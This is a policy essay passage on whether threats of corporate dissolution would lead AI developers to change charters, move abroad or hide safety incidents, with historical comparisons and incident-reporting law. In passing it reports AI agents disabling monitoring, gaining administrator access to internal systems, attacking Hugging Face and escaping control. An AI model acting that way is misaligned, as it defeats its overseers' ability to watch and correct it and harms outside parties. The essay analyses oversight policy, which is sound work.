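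OpenAI has since taken further steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, classified the company's Astra model as the first to reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability and promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy for such models was supposed to set out safeguards before any model reached that level, but it had not. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. California sued OpenAI the same day. The agreement with the states did not require outside assessors, and by then OpenAI was also under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and facing lawsuits from Florida and Texas. None of those cases threatened dissolution, and with so many pressures at once, nobody can credit these steps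 to any one of them.

The agreement could still make the threat of dissolution more credible. California's November suit relies on other laws, but Bonta could separately ask the San Francisco court to enforce the agreement's safety terms. A judge who found a breach could order OpenAI to give the committee information, staff and a say over dangerous tests. If OpenAI disobeyed that order, Delaware would have a much better case for dissolving OpenAI Group than it has today.

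## Whether developers would move or conceal

A developer that fears dissolution could take a charter from another state, move its work abroad, or stay and disclose less about its models. Changing charters is cheap, and large companies did it successfully in the 1890s. Moving a frontier laboratory abroad would be slow and expensive. Concealment costs almost nothing at first, so a state should worry about it most.

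### What the trusts did after losing in court

The sugar trust lost in New York's highest court in June 1890, in the case that produced the *North River* test. By January 1891 its leaders had chartered the American Sugar Refining Company in New Jersey. Econlib's *Refined Sugar and the Sugar Trust* attributes the change to the courts' refusal to accept the older arrangement. The new company then bought four Philadelphia refiners that had made about 33% of the country's sugar, according to the facts in *United States v. Knight Co* (1895). The U.S. Supreme Court let the purchases stand because it read the federal antitrust law of the time as not covering manufacturing, which left the combination larger and harder to attack than it had been before New York won its case.

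New Jersey made this possible when it began to relax two rules in 1888. In most states, a corporation could not own shares in another corporation, and a single shareholder could block a merger. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy 1989) describes the change as an exchange in which the state got incorporation fees and franchise taxes.

Standard Oil took longer to move. On March 2, 1892, Ohio's supreme court held the company's trust agreement void. The court came close to dissolving Standard Oil of Ohio but only ordered it to leave the trust, according to Lamoreaux's *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations* (2023). The federal government later alleged that the company's compliance was a sham. According to the government's account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911), the trust had controlled 84 companies and transferred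 its shares in 64 of them to some of the other 20, which the same people still controlled.

Ohio's attorney general began contempt proceedings in 1897. In January 1899 the group broadened the charter of Standard Oil of New Jersey and raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million. The New Jersey company then issued about $97 million in shares in exchange for the stock of the group's other companies. In 1911, nineteen years after the Ohio decree, the Supreme Court upheld an order breaking up the New Jersey company.

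An AI developer would gain less from a new charter than the trusts did. As Lamoreaux explains, state prosecutors could win by showing that a company had exceeded its charter powers, without proving how far it had restrained trade. The trusts could therefore avoid much of this legal risk by getting a charter from a state with looser company law. Fraud and computer intrusion are illegal in every state, so a new charter would change who could seek a developer's dissolution but would not make its conduct lawful.

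Lamoreaux disputes the common claim among historians that New Jersey started a race among states to weaken their laws. By 1903 only thirteen states had made mergers easier, and most states had begun holding out-of-state companies to the same rules as local ones. But competition did affect New Jersey, which passed strict antitrust laws in 1913 and soon backed away from them for fear of losing charter revenue to Delaware. Delaware now has the same reason to be cautious, because it could lose charter revenue to other states.

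### The National Rifle Association's attempt to leave New York

The NRA tried to use bankruptcy to replace its New York charter with a Texas one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In blow to gun group, judge dismisses NRA bankruptcy case* (2021). It filed for Chapter 11 in Dallas on January 15, 2021, five months after New York sued to dissolve it. Sea Girt LLC, a small Texas company the NRA had formed beforehand, filed alongside it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Dismissal of NRA Chapter 11 Cases*.

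Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's leader, had not told its board that he planned to file for bankruptcy, according to Sather (2021). Texas and sixteen other states supported the NRA in court, and Texas's governor welcomed the planned move, according to the Texas Tribune's *Federal judge dismisses NRA bankruptcy case* (2021). Another state might likewise welcome a developer in trouble with its home state.

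Judge Harlin Hale dismissed the NRA's bankruptcy case on May 11, 2021, after a twelve-day trial. He found that the NRA had not filed in good faith, because it wanted to gain an unfair advantage in New York's lawsuit and avoid the state's regulation. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes him describing the NRA as a "solvent and growing organization" whose finances were the strongest in years. He also thought a successful bankruptcy could have taken away New York's ability to dissolve the NRA.

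A profitable developer that filed for bankruptcy to avoid dissolution would probably lose for the same reason. One that was running out of money, as Character.AI was, could truthfully say it needed protection from its creditors. A judge would then have more trouble deciding whether the state's suit was the real motive for filing. Hale also dismissed the case without prejudice, so the NRA was free to file again.

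### Leaving Delaware today

Under section 266 of the Delaware Code, a solvent Delaware corporation can convert into a corporation of another state if its board and the holders of a majority of its voting shares agree. Until 2022, the law required every stockholder to consent. The company keeps its contracts, staff and model weights after converting.

The best-known departures from Delaware came after a judge there canceled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion, in January 2024. Musk moved SpaceX's charter to Texas the next month, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move in June. Dropbox and Tripadvisor chose Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a move to Texas in 2025. Delaware responded in March 2025 by making it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with controlling owners. In *The Corporate Census*, Verstein (2025) asks whether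 Nevada and Texas could end Delaware's dominance, but most of the Fortune 500 still have Delaware charters.

These companies mainly wanted protection from shareholders' lawsuits, and none appears to have moved to escape an attorney general. Texas would be a strange choice for a developer trying to avoid dissolution, since its attorney general spent 2024 to 2026 trying to close nonprofits and its highest court made such suits easier to start. Nevada also allows quo warranto against corporations. A developer that moved would be relying on the officials now in office, and elections could replace them.

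How fast a developer could leave its home state depends on who controls its votes. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold a majority at Anthropic after its share offering. OpenAI Group would need the cooperation of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints its directors. The California Attorney General's 2025 agreement with OpenAI requires notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, but does not expressly list a change of home state among them.

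Delaware's conversion statute does not expressly stop a company from leaving the state while a suit against it is pending. But the company keeps its obligations and liabilities from before it left, so a fine or damages award would still apply after the move. The company must also accept legal papers in Delaware for claims that arose before the move.

Dissolution is less certain. Once the company has a Nevada charter, Delaware has no charter left to revoke. Delaware's attorney general could argue that exposure to forfeiture is a liability that survives the move, but no reported case appears to have decided this. Nevada could sue, but its attorney general might have no interest in punishing what the company did elsewhere.

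The attorney general can avoid the problem by asking the Court of Chancery, on the day of filing, to forbid the company from converting, merging or selling its main assets until the case ends. A judge should be more willing to grant this order than a ban on training, because it leaves the business running. But a developer that knows it is under investigation could convert before the state files. An attorney general who expects this might have to sue earlier than planned, with less evidence.

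New York has more control over charities. A New York charity generally needs approval from the attorney general or a court to merge or to sell substantially all its assets, which helps explain why the NRA tried bankruptcy.

### OpenAI and California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. About $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle it had "no plans to leave". Both accounts could be true, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

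Leaving California could have weakened the state's power over OpenAI's charitable assets, because that power depends on the charity doing business or holding assets there. The move would not have affected Delaware's power to dissolve the company.

The dispute ended with OpenAI committing to remain in California, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among the state's gains. Sam Altman wrote the same day that he had told Rob Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The written commitment is weaker than Bonta's statement suggests, because it is subject to the directors' legal duties and the Foundation can agree to move either headquarters out of California after giving the state 21 days' notice.

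California did sue, in November 2026. In its reply, as Boone quotes it, OpenAI promised to keep working with Bonta's office and did not threaten to leave. The state may now be in a stronger position than in 2025, because OpenAI no longer needs the state's consent to restructure and has less to gain from threatening to leave.

Lamoreaux's history gives another reason to doubt that companies can easily frighten states by threatening to leave. The states that eased off prosecuting the trusts were mostly those where the trusts had invested heavily and would have found it hardest to leave. She attributes this pattern to local politics, with business interests more influential in the East and farmers more influential in the West. On that view, California's attorney general has more to fear from the industry's influence in the state than from its departure.

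### Why going abroad did not protect Binance

Cryptocurrency exchanges are a useful comparison because some of them moved repeatedly. Binance started in China in 2017, soon left for Japan and then announced a move to Malta. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, later said that it had no headquarters. Its main product was software, and it could serve customers from almost anywhere.

American authorities reached Binance through its American customers. Federal law required any business that transmitted money for people in the United States to register and guard against money laundering, wherever its offices were. Prosecutors used the company's messages to show that its managers knew they had valuable American customers and had helped some of them hide their locations.

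In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, leave the American market and accept outside monitors. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, travelled from the United Arab Emirates to Seattle to plead guilty, resigned, and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

The Binance case is good evidence that a company cannot sell to Americans from abroad and ignore federal law. It is less encouraging for a state that wants to dissolve a developer. Binance had operated for six years when it pleaded guilty, and it remained in business. No American state could have dissolved its foreign companies. A developer that took a foreign charter would likewise escape its home state's power to dissolve it, but it could still be prosecuted or sued in the United States.

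### What ties a frontier developer down

A frontier developer could copy its weights to another country in hours, but it would need enormous computing power to use them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, so those shares are approximate. The International Energy Agency put the American share of data centers' electricity use in 2024 at 45%, with China at 25% and Europe at 15%. That measure includes ordinary web and business computing, which probably explains why the American share is lower.

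These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since been building abroad. OpenAI and its partners, for example, announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Such a site takes years to build because it needs land, a grid connection or its own power plant, and many chips. A company sued this year could not move most of its training before the case began.

The federal government could also block the move. For years, American export rules have required a licence to send the most advanced chips to China and much of the Middle East. A developer could buy chips more freely in Britain or Japan, but those countries have their own regulators and less spare electricity. The government would be unlikely to help a leading laboratory move to a country it distrusts.

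A developer could break its other ties to the United States more easily one at a time than all at once. Many researchers have families and homes around San Francisco and could find another job there within days. Investors would owe tax on their gains if the company exchanged their shares for shares in a new foreign parent. If the same investors owned at least 80% of that parent, federal law would generally tax it as an American company. American businesses and government agencies might hesitate to trust a supplier that had left the country to avoid a court.

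A partial move is more realistic. A developer could keep its charter, offices and customers in the United States and run its riskiest training or tests in an overseas data center. A court could still dissolve the company, and an injunction would also bind its conduct abroad. But inspectors would find it harder to visit the site, and a foreign government might refuse to help them. The developer would mainly gain secrecy, which it can get more easily at home.

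### Why heavier penalties can stop a company from looking

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, explained how a heavy penalty can discourage a company from monitoring its employees. Monitoring deters some crimes because employees expect to be caught, but it also uncovers crimes that the government might never have found. Under strict liability, the company is penalized for those crimes even if it tried to prevent them.

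Arlen wrote about employees, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents that break into other companies' systems. The numbers below are invented.

| Company's approach | Intrusions a year | Chance that the state learns of each | Intrusions the state learns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Monitoring that prevents some intrusions | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Monitoring that prevents most intrusions | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

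Suppose the penalty is $1 million for each intrusion the state learns of. The middle approach prevents four intrusions a year but raises the company's expected penalties from $1 million to $3 million. If the penalty is $100 million, they rise from $100 million to $300 million, so the heavier penalty makes the company less willing to adopt monitoring that protects the public. In contrast, the monitoring in the bottom row prevents most intrusions and halves the expected penalties, so a heavier penalty makes the company more willing to pay for it.

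Arlen's argument is therefore strongest where monitoring finds problems without preventing many of them. That may describe AI testing today, because a company can more easily record what its agents did than train them never to cause such problems.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes measures that prevent wrongdoing from "policing measures", which make punishment more likely. A secure test environment is mostly prevention, and strict liability encourages it. Reading agents' logs, investigating incidents and reporting them are policing, and strict liability can discourage all three. A legislature that only raised fines might therefore get more secure test environments but less careful investigations.

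They also point out that a company has trouble making its promises believable. It may tell staff that it will report every serious violation, but once a violation has happened, reporting it would hurt the company. Staff who understand this will not believe the promise. Greatly reducing the penalty for companies that report gives managers a reason to keep it.

Dissolution adds to the problem because it depends heavily on what managers knew. A judge would look for persistent misconduct, and the best evidence of it is a series of internal reports warning managers about the same fault, so a company that wrote no reports would be easier to defend.

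Few developers would stop monitoring their agents completely, because agents can damage the company's own systems and lose its customers' data. Developers are more likely to change what employees write down, by having them discuss incidents in meetings instead of messages or by having lawyers run every investigation so that the company can claim legal privilege. An engineer trying to learn from an earlier incident might then find no record of it.

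### How large the reward for reporting must be

Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell studied how the law should treat people who report their own violations. Suppose a company faces a $50 million fine and a 10% chance of being caught, so its expected fine is $5 million. If the fine for reporting itself is slightly less than $5 million, the company does better by reporting, and the law deters the violation about as much as before.

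*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two benefits of self-reporting. The state saves the cost of finding the violations that companies report, and those companies face a definite penalty rather than an uncertain one. Early reporting of an AI incident would also let other developers fix the same fault before it caused more harm.

Modest leniency fails because reporting makes punishment much more likely. If reporting raises the chance of punishment from 10% to 100%, the penalty has to fall by more than 90% before the company is better off reporting. A 50% discount would leave it with an expected penalty five times as high as if it had kept quiet.

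Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the federal guidelines for sentencing companies made this mistake. They offer reduced penalties for compliance programs, reporting and cooperation, but the reductions are too small to offset the greater risk of punishment these measures create. The smallest percentage reductions go to large companies whose managers took part in the crime, where the government most needs help from inside. She cites a finding that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect in 1991 as before. This is weak support for her argument, because the length of a crime depends on much besides sentencing.

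Kaplow and Shavell's theory covers offenders who already know what they did and must decide whether to tell the state, while Arlen's covers a company that must first spend money to find out. A reward for reporting helps in both cases, but it has no effect on a company that would rather not know unless the state also penalizes it for failing to look.

### Incident reports under current AI laws

Current laws require AI developers to report some incidents but offer them little in return. The table compares three sets of rules.

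| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident happened |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | When the developer becomes aware of the incident |

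All three deadlines depend on the developer's knowledge, so a company that reads its agents' logs every day will have more deadlines to meet than one that seldom looks. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it favors less careful companies.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fell into that second category. Many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI later admitted may have required no report.

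A developer that reports gets no immunity in California. The law exempts reports from public records requests, but the state's Office of Emergency Services can pass them to other state agencies, so one could reach the attorney general. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a dissolution suit might prefer to withhold a report and risk the law's maximum fine of $1 million.

California's suit against OpenAI could lead cautious lawyers at rival companies to advise publishing less, which would be the wrong lesson to draw. Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that agents could disable monitoring. According to Boone, OpenAI also says it has created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Each incident the framework finds could become further evidence for the state.

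That reading leaves out important facts. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the attack, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its known incidents. A company that had found the attack itself and promptly handed over every record would have been in a better position, though nobody can say how much better. Bonta could make this clearer by publishing how he would have treated such a company.

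### Models that outsiders never see

Concealment is easiest before release. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when deploying it, and customers and independent testers can then find faults. A developer worried about penalties could delay release and use the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments. It would lose sales but could gain an advantage in building the next model.

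The California Attorney General alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. The complaint also describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Because the attack had no outside victim to report it, if OpenAI had concealed it, the public would probably have learned of it only if an employee revealed it.

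California's transparency law partly covers internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also explain in their safety frameworks how they manage that risk. But the developers make the assessments and write the summaries themselves. Unless the state can compare the summaries with computing records or test logs, it may not be able to tell whether a reassuring one reflects good safety or poor monitoring.

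Although a large training run is hard to hide, a company can conceal what happened during a test. A state that wants to learn about unreleased models should therefore require developers to keep complete logs of agents' activity, store copies where neither the agents nor their managers can alter them, and let an outside evaluator choose which tests to inspect. These requirements should apply whether or not an incident has occurred, so that developers gain nothing by not looking for incidents.

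### Making disclosure safer than concealment

Arlen and Kraakman favor high penalties that fall sharply for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. Those companies would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so $5 million of harm with a 25% chance of detection would cost them $20 million. Without this remaining penalty, a company that followed every procedure could ignore the harm its activities still caused and might run too many dangerous tests.

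Dissolution could be the high penalty in such a system. The next table gives a developer's expected loss if dissolution would cost its owners $100 billion and the state has a 30% chance of discovering misconduct the company hides. The figures are again invented and leave out fines.

| Chance of dissolution once the state knows | Expected loss if the company hides | Expected loss if it reports |
|---|---|---|
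| 2% in either case | $600 million | $2 billion |
| 20% if it hid the misconduct, 2% if it reported | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% if it hid the misconduct, zero if it reported | $6 billion | Zero |

The threat of dissolution encourages developers to conceal incidents if the state treats those that report and those that conceal alike, but it encourages reporting if it falls mainly on those that conceal. An attorney general could make this distinction without new legislation by publishing a policy of not seeking dissolution over an incident that a developer reports promptly, investigates fully and takes steps to prevent from happening again.

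Delaware's attorney general could make this promise more credibly than most, because nobody else can ask the court to revoke a charter under section 284. But the promise would not bind a successor, and it would not stop California, the federal government or injured customers from suing over what the report revealed. The legislature could help by barring the use of a report as evidence in a dissolution case while leaving the underlying logs available. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had given companies some form of this privilege for their own environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws gave companies poor incentives, and a broad privilege could also keep victims from learning what had happened.

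Federal prosecutors offer much greater leniency than the sentencing guidelines do. Since 1999 the Justice Department has encouraged them not to charge companies that report their crimes and cooperate. According to Arlen, only about one convicted company a year, on average, had reported its own crime, which suggests that most companies that report avoid conviction. This figure does not measure how many others stayed silent. Leniency works especially well against price-fixing because each company fears that a partner will confess first, but a developer that hides a failed safety test has no such partner to fear.

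Employees can take that partner's place. California's law protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Engineers outside the safety team may have less protection, although they could be the first to see an agent misbehave.

The threat of dissolution may also discourage employees from speaking up. Many own shares in their company, and a report that led to its closure could cost them and their colleagues a lot of money. A state could pay rewards, as the SEC does for tips about securities fraud. But in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen says the SEC appears to receive more complaints than it can process and pays awards in only a tiny portion of cases. A state office with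 a few AI specialists could be overwhelmed sooner, and a small chance of a reward might not persuade someone with valuable shares to come forward.

Reserving dissolution for concealment would exclude some serious misconduct. A company could report every intrusion on time and keep running the same dangerous tests, so dissolution should also be available against a developer that repeats a violation after a court has ordered it to stop. The attorney general would also have to prove that managers knew what they were hiding. Destroyed records, such as those Arthur Andersen shredded, can help prove this. A lack of records is harder to interpret, because the company may never have investigated.

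The policy should also give a company that has already hidden something a reason to disclose it. If one late report meant certain dissolution, managers who had concealed a small incident would have a strong reason to conceal the next one too. A late but voluntary report should therefore reduce the penalty, though by less than a prompt one.
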